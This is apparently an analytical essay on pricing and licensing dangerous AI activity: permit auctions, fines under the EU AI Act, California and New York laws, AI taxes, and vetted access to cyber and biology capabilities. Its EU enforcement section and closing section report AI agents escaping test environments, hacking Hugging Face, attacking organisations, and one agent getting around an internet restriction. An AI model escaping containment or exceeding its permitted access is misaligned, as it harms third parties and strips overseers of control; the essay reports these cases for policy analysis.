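All these auctions work best with many bidders, but only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models. If three developers want one licence each and the regulator offers four, the price falls to zero. A reserve price, the lowest bid the regulator will accept, prevents this. If the regulator sets it at the expected harm of the activity, it acts as a Pigouvian fee, and competition can only raise the price above it. The reserve price still cannot exceed the highest fee the regulator can enforce.

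A large bidder can lower the price by buying less than it wants. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011) gives an example in which a seller auctions two items one after the other. The large bidder values each item at 5, while the small bidder needs only one and values it at 4. If the large bidder wins the first item, the small bidder will push the price of the second up to 4. If the small bidder wins the first item, the large bidder can get the second for nothing. The large bidder therefore bids no more than 1 for the first item and loses it. The seller earns 1 in total, and the items produce a total value of 9 instead of 10.

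Bidders can also signal to each other. When the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned radio licences, some companies used the last digits of their bids to warn others away from particular licences. A regulator can make such tactics harder by accepting only round-number bids and hiding who made each bid. The compliance auction is also vulnerable to collusion. If developers agree to submit models that only just pass, the regulator still gives half of them a bonus, and they all save what they would have spent on exceeding the standard.

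A company may also buy permits it doesn't intend to use. Suppose an established developer earns $100 million a year as the only one in a market, and two developers would earn $40 million each. A newcomer will pay at most $40 million for a one-year permit. The established developer loses $60 million if the newcomer gets it, so it outbids the newcomer and leaves the permit unused. The regulator might take the high price as a sign that the activity is valuable, although the price partly reflects the value of keeping others out.

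Hoarding permits may reduce harm, because an unused permit means less of the dangerous activity. But it also raises prices for customers and leaves one company in control of a powerful technology. If the regulator wants less of the activity, it should lower the cap, so that safety doesn't depend on what one company finds profitable.

A holding limit stops hoarding more directly. If there are 10 permits and no company may hold more than 4, at least three companies must hold permits for all of them to be in use. The limit has to treat companies under common ownership as one. It also guards against the worst case in Kang's analysis, in which the buyer willing to pay the most does the most harm. But a holding limit can rule out a training run that needs half the permits. It also creates more operators to supervise, and if competition makes them hurry, three developers may be more dangerous than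 a single careful one.

Permits that expire after a year or two let the regulator lower the cap or exclude an operator whose safety record has worsened. They are less effective against hoarding, because a company that gains $60 million a year by keeping a newcomer out can afford to pay up to that much for permits every year. Short terms also discourage developers from building data centres that take years to pay for themselves. The regulator can reduce this problem by letting a quarter of the permits expire each year, so that a developer never has to renew all its permits at once.

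Regulators sometimes discourage hoarding by taking back unused licences. This rule is risky for hazardous activities, because a developer might train a dangerous model just to keep its permit. A safer rule would let holders return unused permits for a partial refund and let the regulator cancel them.

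## Fees and fines in current AI law

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York impose fines on developers who break the rules, and New York will also bill the largest developers for its regulator's costs. None of these laws sells or auctions permits for dangerous activities. The fines still matter to a government that wants to sell licences, because companies won't pay more for a licence than they expect to lose by going without one.

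### Fines on model developers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document their models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

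A provider risks this fine if it breaks the rules, withholds information or gives false answers, ignores an order to fix a problem, or refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model. The Commission has to show intent or negligence and must hear the provider before imposing the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage applies only to companies with a higher turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million whose model helps someone attack a hospital faces a maximum fine of €15 million, while a company with a turnover of €40 billion that only failed to complete its paperwork faces a maximum of €1.2 billion. The actual fine should reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, so severity affects the fine but not the ceiling.

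California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. If they don't, or if they make false statements about the risks, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The law doesn't create a licence or a registration fee.

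New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York and California require identical risk plans and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Under California's law, it is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

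New York gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents to an office in its Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue those who break the law. AI Law Wiki reports that the final version cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers that don't file a required disclosure owe $1,000 a day.

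### The licence fees these fines could support

In the simple model, the highest enforceable fee equals the expected fine. The table shows that fee for two detection probabilities, assuming a company has a turnover of $40 billion and receives the maximum fine for a single violation.

| Fine | Maximum | Highest fee if detection is 10% | Highest fee if detection is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $120 million | $12 million |
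| California, or New York for a first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 | $30,000 |

None of these fines is for operating without a licence, because no such licence exists. The table shows what would happen if a government introduced one and enforced it with fines of the same size.

A fee of $100,000 covers the expected harm of an activity with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the Pigouvian fee is $1 million, and if the state detects only 10% of violations, the fine has to be $10 million. New York's original penalty for a first violation would have been just large enough. Under the final version, the state could still reach $10 million, but it would have to prove several violations.

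The EU's maximum fine could support much higher fees, but typical fines may be lower than the maximum. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the fee of $120 million would fall to $12 million. A start-up with €2 million in the bank also couldn't pay a fine of €15 million in full.

Detection here also has to include every step between an offence and a penalty. Suppose the Commission has an 80% chance of learning about an incident, a 50% chance of showing that the AI Act covers it, a 50% chance of proving negligence and a 50% chance of winning in court. The chance of a fine is then 10%, even though the Commission learns about most incidents. Better monitoring could raise that chance to at most 12.5%, while clearer legal rules could double it to 20%.

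### European enforcement up to December 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model providers, calls the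 Commission's earlier approach very cooperative. He now thinks the Commission expects providers to have their documents ready.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a fine for failing to report does little to reveal such incidents unless it also makes developers watch their agents more closely.

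Virkkunen also said that several American states were investigating. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not cover the escapes, because it exempts some research and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. If research is exempt, the expected fine for a dangerous internal experiment is zero, however easily the Commission can detect it.

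Politics may also make the Commission cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a letter from researchers and campaigners, who argued that the credibility of the rules depends on the Commission using its penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

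Lukyanov's theoretical paper *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2026) supports her concern. It models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to carry out audits. Each time no audit takes place, the firm becomes more confident that the inspector lacks the capacity. After enough missed audits, a firm that cares only about its profits starts breaking the rules, even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible.

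In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator is short of staff. An understaffed regulator audits the company in 5% of quarters, while a well-staffed one does so in 30%, so the company initially puts the chance of an audit in a given quarter at 25%. Its estimate falls to 17% after five quarters without an audit and to 9% after ten. If every audit catches a violation and the fine is $1.2 billion, the highest enforceable fee falls from $300 million to about $200 million and then to $108 million, even though the law and the regulator's staff haven't changed.

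An audit after the fifth quarter would raise the company's estimate back to 26%, even if the auditor found nothing wrong. Regulators may therefore benefit from telling companies about audits that end without a penalty. Lukyanov's model assumes that firms see every audit and that a firm caught breaking the rules permanently loses its business with the inspector, so it fits a licensing system better than the AI Act. The Commission's requests for information also show companies that someone is working on their cases, although they aren't audits.

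### Losing access to the market

Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, besides imposing fines, the Commission has been able since August to evaluate models and restrict access to them. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine.

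For a large company, he could easily be right. Suppose a company earns a quarter of its $40 billion turnover in the EU and keeps 40 cents of each dollar after running costs. It makes $4 billion a year there, so a six-month suspension costs it $2 billion, compared with a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. If it has a 10% chance of incurring both penalties, the suspension adds $200 million to its expected loss, which raises the highest enforceable fee from $120 million to $320 million.

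A suspension that ends when the company complies also gives it a reason to act quickly. In this example, a company that fixes the problem in two weeks loses about $150 million. A fixed fine costs the same whether the company takes two weeks or six months. The threat of suspension can also work on a company without enough assets to pay a fine, as long as it expects to make money in Europe.

The main weakness is that a suspension also hurts customers. If European hospitals and software companies depend on the model, the Commission may hesitate to remove it, and developers will expect it to hesitate. If they think the chance of a suspension is only 1%, the threat adds $20 million to the highest enforceable fee instead of $200 million. The threat is probably more credible against a new model that few people use yet.

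In a letter to EU leaders summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners call for the Commission to be ready to use the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

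### Charging companies for their regulator

New York's RAISE Act charges large developers a fee even if they have not broken the law. Before building, deploying or running a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement identifying the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. It must also pay a share of the Department of Financial Services' costs of administering these disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

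This assessment resembles a licence fee because the developer has to file before it may operate, but the amount depends on the regulator's spending. If the office costs $10 million a year and five developers share the bill equally, each pays $2 million, whether its models have an expected harm of $1 million or $500 million. If a sixth developer joins, each pays about $1.7 million, although the total risk has probably risen. A Pigouvian fee wouldn't fall just because there were more developers.

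The $1,000 daily penalty might be too small to enforce a $2 million fee. A developer that never files owes $365,000 a year in penalties. If that were the only consequence, the highest enforceable fee would be $365,000, even if the state detected every violation. In practice, the state could presumably sue for the unpaid assessment, and few large companies would want a public dispute over a missed filing.

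The EU has used cost recovery on a larger scale. Its 2022 Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an annual supervisory fee. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides the total among the services, mainly by their average number of monthly users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit, and the others cover any resulting shortfall. The fees totalled about €45 million for the first year.

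In an invented example, supervision costs €10 million and three platforms have 100 million, 60 million and 40 million users. Their initial shares, in proportion to their users, are €5 million, €3 million and €2 million. The smallest platform made a loss, so its ceiling is zero. The other two made profits of €20 billion and €10 billion, which give them ceilings of €10 million and €5 million. They divide the smallest platform's €2 million in proportion to their users and pay €6.25 million and €3.75 million, both below their ceilings.

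Meta and TikTok challenged their fees. Meta complained that companies with large audiences could pay nothing if they made a loss, leaving others to pay too much. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set their fees, but on procedural grounds. The Commission had put its method for counting users in those decisions, and the court ruled that it should have used a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

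The court let the fees stand temporarily and gave the Commission up to twelve months after the judgments became final to replace the decisions. The Commission said the court had found nothing wrong with the fee itself or its amount, and announced it would adopt the method in the proper form.

Basing fees on the number of users makes some sense for platforms, because a post that reaches more people can do more harm and may need more supervision. It would make less sense for AI models, since a very dangerous model may have few users. Capping fees according to profits would be even worse, since an unprofitable laboratory with a dangerous model would pay nothing.

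A cost-recovery fee can make a harm-based fee easier to enforce if it pays for inspectors. If better inspections raise the chance of detection from 10% to 15%, a fine of $1.2 billion can enforce a licence fee of up to $180 million instead of $120 million. A government could therefore start with a small charge that pays for supervision and add a charge for harm once it can enforce one.

### When a fine becomes a fee

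Robert Cooter's article *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) explains why lawmakers might prefer a fine to a fee. With a fee, a company pays a little more for each extra bit of harm, so it adjusts its behaviour gradually. A fine makes the company's costs jump as soon as it falls below the legal standard, and if the jump is large enough, nearly every company will do just enough to meet the standard.

If the law requires $5 million of safety testing and the expected fine for doing less is $20 million, every company that can afford the testing will do it. The same is true if the expected fine is $10 million or $30 million, so the regulator doesn't need to know exactly how much harm poor testing causes. But it does need to know that $5 million is the right amount to require. Cooter therefore recommends prices when officials can measure harm more easily than they can identify the right behaviour, and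 sanctions when the opposite is true.

This supports the choice of fines in current AI law. A regulator can check whether a developer published a risk plan and followed it, but it can't reliably estimate the expected harm of a new model. But California's fine is too small to make companies comply on its own. If complying costs $5 million and the expected fine is $100,000, a company that only compares costs will pay the fine.

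The best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a fee comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and when some came late, a teacher had to stay behind.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its old level, while at the other four it didn't rise.

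At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine, but parents kept coming late just as often. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about the unpaid favour until the fine turned it into a service they could buy, and they still saw it as a service after the fine ended. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and concluded from the small fine that the consequences weren't serious.

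The fine was tiny compared with the 1,400 shekels parents paid each month. A fine of 500 shekels would almost certainly have got most of them to be on time again. The experiment therefore shows that a small fine can be worse than none where people had been cooperating for other reasons, not that fines fail in general.

Companies differ from parents, but the second explanation could easily apply to them. A developer that doesn't know how a government will react to an unreported incident may be careful. If it learns that the worst outcome is a $1 million payment, it may relax. A company with an annual turnover of $40 billion takes in that much every 13 minutes. Some developers also tested their models and published safety plans before any law required it, and a low fine might weaken their sense that these are duties. If the government later repealed the fine, developers might not return to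 their old habits.

Several features of the current laws make their fines look less like fees. New York triples the maximum fine for repeat offenders, and the EU fines only intentional or negligent violations, whereas an ordinary fee is the same each time and doesn't depend on motive. An investigation also brings bad publicity and may lead customers to ask questions. If a regulator orders a company to stop the violation as well as fining it, the company clearly can't just pay and continue.

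### Proposals to tax AI

A tax has the opposite problem, because it is meant to be an ordinary cost of doing business. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, examine how governments could tax AI to discourage harm, compensate the people harmed or pay for supervision. They warn that companies may treat a tax as a moral licence to continue, which is most worrying when the damage is irreversible. They also think some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be unsuitable for taxation, because putting a price on them implies that some violation is acceptable.

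They compare several things that a government could tax:

| What the government taxes | What the tax measures | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the small pieces of text that models process | Use of AI services that companies sell | Most of the training that produces new models |
| Purchases of computing power | Training and use in rented data centres | Companies that build their own data centres |
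| Electricity and water in data centres | All work done there, including training | Unrelated computing pays too, and companies may move elsewhere |
| Profits above a set level | Unusually large gains from AI | Useful and harmful activities pay the same |

Faivre and Cen don't recommend one of these over the others. They argue that a tax to discourage harm should fall as directly as possible on the harmful activity, while a tax to share the gains can fall on profits. Electricity and water are the easiest to measure because utilities already meter them. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, so measuring use precisely isn't enough to set the right tax rate.

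They suggest that a tax on excess profits may be appropriate for the risks of the largest models because it reaches the companies that gain the most. They acknowledge that it doesn't price any particular harm. A developer that makes its model safer without changing its profit pays the same tax, so the tax raises money from risky companies more than it reduces the risk. They also discuss lower taxes for models that score well on safety tests. That would reward safety directly, but companies could prepare a model for the test without making it much safer.

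A tax seems easier to justify when the aim is to pay for enforcement. States such as California, Colorado and Illinois have passed AI laws that need enforcing, and Faivre and Cen report that the federal centre responsible for AI testing standards received up to $10 million for 2026. A tax of 0.1% on $40 billion of revenue would raise $40 million, four times as much. But the legislature would have to reserve the money for supervision, or it could be spent on something else.

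The other problems are familiar from ordinary taxes. Companies may lobby for exemptions, pass the cost to customers, move their computing to another country or reorganise to stay just below a threshold. Faivre and Cen point out that even deciding who counts as an AI developer is hard, since most businesses adapt models that others have trained. One of their suggestions is to tax companies that advertise their products as AI, which would also discourage exaggerated claims.

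Irwin and colleagues have worked out their token tax in more detail. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar that a provider charges for tokens. It would cover only sales to final customers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Only AI companies above a certain revenue would be subject to it. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so a country with no AI companies of its own could still collect the tax.

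The tax requires someone to check how many tokens a company sold. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to do this in up to three steps:

1. The cloud provider tries to verify the count from outside, using its own records.
2. If that fails, it applies a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, the company must let auditors see how the model produces its output.

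They admit that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so for now auditors would need the full access of the third, which companies will resist because it exposes their trade secrets. A company can also hide the tokens its model uses for reasoning from the customer, or run a cheaper model than it claims.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens to one on computing operations, although they accept that operations may be easier to audit. In their example, a provider learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half as many operations. A tax on operations would fall by half, even though the text replaces just as much human work, while a tax on tokens would stay the same. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the bill, so the tax would fall if the provider passed its savings on to customers. A fixed charge would avoid this, but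 it would have to differ between models and languages, because the number of tokens in the same sentence varies with both.

They also expect opposition from the United States, which threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services. They suggest that countries introduce the tax as a group and, to protect innovation, phase it in only once AI profits become very large.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines would pay nothing, and Irwin and colleagues list detecting such users as an unsolved research problem.

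## Cyber and biological capabilities: restricted access and the detection of misuse

As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic run private licensing schemes for their models' most dangerous capabilities. Both companies ask who a customer is and what the work is for before letting them use the models to write working attacks on software, or to do sensitive biology research without constant refusals. Price plays almost no part in who gets access. Approved customers must follow conditions, and either company can reject an applicant or withdraw access.

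### Who qualifies

OpenAI began its cyber programme in February with automated identity checks for individuals and a few partners. By April it was admitting thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI then split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security testing, which can write working attacks on systems the customer has permission to test.

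Red access provides most of the additional capability. On a set of advanced requests that OpenAI compiled, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95%.

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key for signing in. Only organisations can apply for Red. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access, according to OpenAI's guide to the programme. An outside firm checks an organisation's business before OpenAI does its own review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must normally connect from an approved internet address.

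OpenAI was stricter with Astra, the first model it placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and promised to extend it to Blue customers later (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. In late November, only Red customers could use Astra with fewer refusals.

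Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in their own software. It initially chose them by how much damage an attack on them could do. When about 150 more organisations joined, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Security professionals can now apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Individuals can get only the lowest, Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government. It considers the applicant's work, its security controls and the customers it ultimately serves. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the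 police, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

A security firm that wants to use its Anthropic access for customers needs separate approval for each service. Its own staff must operate the model, and customers may receive only finished work, such as a report or a repaired program. This limits the number of people who can give the model instructions.

In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, an institution and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must name someone responsible for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a more selective scheme for institutions with service agreements, in which OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic vets life scientists through its own programme.

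### What the companies record and charge

A provider needs records to investigate misuse. By default, customers using Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* must let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic's cyber programme also normally requires human review of automatically flagged requests. Some customers have an exemption from data retention, which they can keep for now. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in their own systems while it continues to run automatic checks on the data.

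A thirty-day retention period may be too short if a victim is slow to notice an attack. Suppose a hospital discovers a break-in after 60 days and the police trace it to a Mythos customer. The provider may already have deleted the relevant requests, unless it had a reason to keep them. Longer retention would help such investigations, but the larger store of information about flaws in customers' networks would itself be a target for thieves.

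Companies charge by the token. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Quartz (2026) reports that in June the public could buy Claude Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, for $10 and $50. *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens* reports that the restricted Mythos 5 had the same input price as Fable 5. By November, Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.2, cost $8 and $40.

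A job that reads 50 million tokens and writes 10 million would therefore have cost $2,500 on Mythos Preview and costs $800 on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic describes the newer model as its most capable for cybersecurity, so a price based on harm would be unlikely to fall by 68% unless vetting had improved enormously. Computing costs and competition are a more likely explanation.

OpenAI launched both Daybreak tiers without publishing a price for either, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber*. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers $1 billion of subsidised use over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, charities and volunteers who maintain open-source software. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help such volunteers.

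### Why the companies don't select by price

A defender and a criminal may want the same capability, and a higher price would do little to separate them because the criminal may be able to pay more. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that access should grow "with trust, validation, and safeguards".

Suppose a volunteer who maintains a widely used program would pay $1,000 to search it for flaws with an AI model, and fixing them would save its users $2 million. An extortionist would pay up to $100,000 for the same model. Any price that keeps out the extortionist also keeps out the volunteer. Because the volunteer's work benefits other people, the best price for the volunteer is probably below cost. This is a good economic argument for the credits.

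Identity checks can do better even if they make mistakes. In another invented example, 1,000 defenders and 10 attackers apply. Each defender would prevent $10,000 of harm, and each attacker would cause $5 million.

| Policy | Defenders admitted | Attackers admitted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 1,000 | 10 | −$40 million |
| Checks that stop nine attackers | 950 | 1 | +$4.5 million |
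| Checks that stop eight attackers | 950 | 2 | −$0.5 million |

The companies also need to monitor people they have approved, because one additional attacker turns a gain into a loss. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form says OpenAI doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. An honest applicant can later change jobs, lose a password or decide to steal from an employer.

OpenAI requires customers to pass a review, and its guide says that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access. But the company has a financial interest in approving customers. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A regulator would want to know whether reviewers lose anything when they reject a large customer.

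### What a public licence could add

Private vetting gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that fails the review could lose business to an approved rival. OpenAI's biology terms also let the company suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund. A public authority could publish its criteria, explain refusals and hear appeals.

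The authority could also issue a licence that every provider has to check. Unless the companies share information about banned customers, someone OpenAI excludes can try Anthropic. With a public register, the authority could revoke access to both at once. A false statement to the authority could also be a crime, whereas one on a company's form is mainly a breach of contract.

OpenAI's biology terms require customers to cover third-party claims if someone uses the customer's approved access in violation of the terms. That protects OpenAI better than it protects the public, since a small laboratory may not have the money to pay. A public licence could require insurance for harms that insurers can cover.

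Government control has drawbacks. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, but a public authority might take months while attackers use other tools. A government might also favour its own intelligence agencies, the kind of customer that Anthropic treats with caution. Foreign hospitals and banks need protection too, but may struggle to get a licence from the US government.

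American officials already have some of this power. Anthropic's announcements show that the US government placed export controls on Mythos 5 for part of 2026, and that Anthropic restored access for some American organisations after the government approved it. A public authority could take over the reviews for the highest tier and leave the other reviews to the companies under common rules. A modest fee could pay for the reviews, but charging every applicant for the average harm would make defenders pay for harm that attackers cause.

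### Detecting cyber misuse on hosted models

When a model runs on the provider's computers, the provider receives every request and has a chance to notice an attack before it succeeds. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude against at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 in ransom.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it believed the Chinese state supported. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

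These reports show that providers can detect serious misuse, though sometimes only after the first break-ins. They don't show how often providers miss it. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have more reason to publish a successful investigation than one that came too late.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a person whose request is refused can try again or go elsewhere unless somebody detects the misuse, connects it to an account and acts on it. The test requests may also be easier or harder to refuse than those of real attackers.

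Verified customers' activity is hard to interpret. A security tester and an intruder can send a model the same instructions, and a provider can't tell from the conversation alone whether the network's owner has given permission. A public authority could help by running a register in which owners record the tests they have authorised. A provider could then check a customer's claim to have permission in seconds, although the register would need strong protection because it would list networks with suspected weaknesses.

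### Biology and DNA orders

Biological misuse can still be detected after an AI system has given advice, because a person may need to order DNA from a manufacturer to act on it. Many manufacturers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check the customer, which gives the authorities a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the AI provider.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested how well sellers screen orders in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*. With the FBI's approval, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. No single fragment could infect anyone. The test shows that many sellers failed to recognise a suspicious order from a customer who looked legitimate, but it doesn't measure the chance of catching a criminal, who may not look legitimate.

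Screening can also improve. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins and found that screening software missed many of the new designs. After its makers updated the software, it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful.

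Even if screening software missed only 3% of dangerous orders, staff would still have many false alarms to examine. Suppose companies receive a million orders, 10 of them dangerous, and the software flags 97% of the dangerous orders and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then have about 10,000 alerts to examine, of which about 10 are real. They need to know who the customer is to tell which alerts are real, and a company that skips this check to save money weakens the system. Where no law requires screening, companies that screen carefully also lose business to those that don't.

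Some misusers may leave no trace before they do harm. If someone gets advice from a model running on their own computer and already works with the dangerous material lawfully, neither an AI provider nor a DNA company has anything to detect. Controls inside the laboratory are then the main defence. Estimates of harm from an escaped pathogen vary so much that a fee based on the chance of detecting such a person would have almost no evidence behind it.

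### Open-weight models as unlicensed supply

The developer of an open-weight model can't see what other people do with it on their own machines, so it can't refuse a request, keep a record or close an account. Users can also remove the safeguards the developer built in. Open-weight models compete with restricted services much as illegal cannabis dealers competed with licensed shops and limited what those shops could charge, although publishing and downloading the models is generally legal.

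The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, with 58 points, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Neither comparison measures cyber or biological ability directly, so open-weight models could be much further behind, or much closer, in a dangerous skill.

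The gap limits the fee a government can charge for hosted access. Let *v* be what the hosted model is worth to a user, *w* what the best open-weight model is worth, and *c* the extra cost of running the open-weight model. If using an open-weight model without a licence carries no expected fine, the user will pay at most *v − w + c* for the licence, on top of the hosted model's normal price.

Suppose hosted access is worth $10,000 a month to a user after the normal price, while an open-weight model is worth $7,000 and costs $1,000 to run. The user would then pay a fee of up to $4,000 before switching. If a better open-weight model is worth $8,500 and costs the same to run, the limit falls to $2,500. A higher fee would move users to a model that nobody monitors, and users who want to hide what they are doing might be among the first to leave.

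An attacker who fails the identity checks can only use an open-weight model, so cheaper hosted access makes no difference. The restrictions give defenders time to fix flaws before an open-weight model can find them. If a new model reveals 1,000 flaws and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every month, 125 are left if an open-weight model matches it after three months, and about 16 if that takes six months.

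This is a reason to give defenders cheap access during the lag, when repairs do the most good. It also means that restrictions on a particular capability lose most of their value once open-weight models have it, although the provider may still want to keep its records.

### When the laboratory's own agents break in

The misuse discussed so far was by customers, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

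Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the dates in OpenAI's technical report. Anadolu Agency reported that the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models happened during badly configured tests dating back to April. In September, according to Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet use and contacted an outside chatbot.

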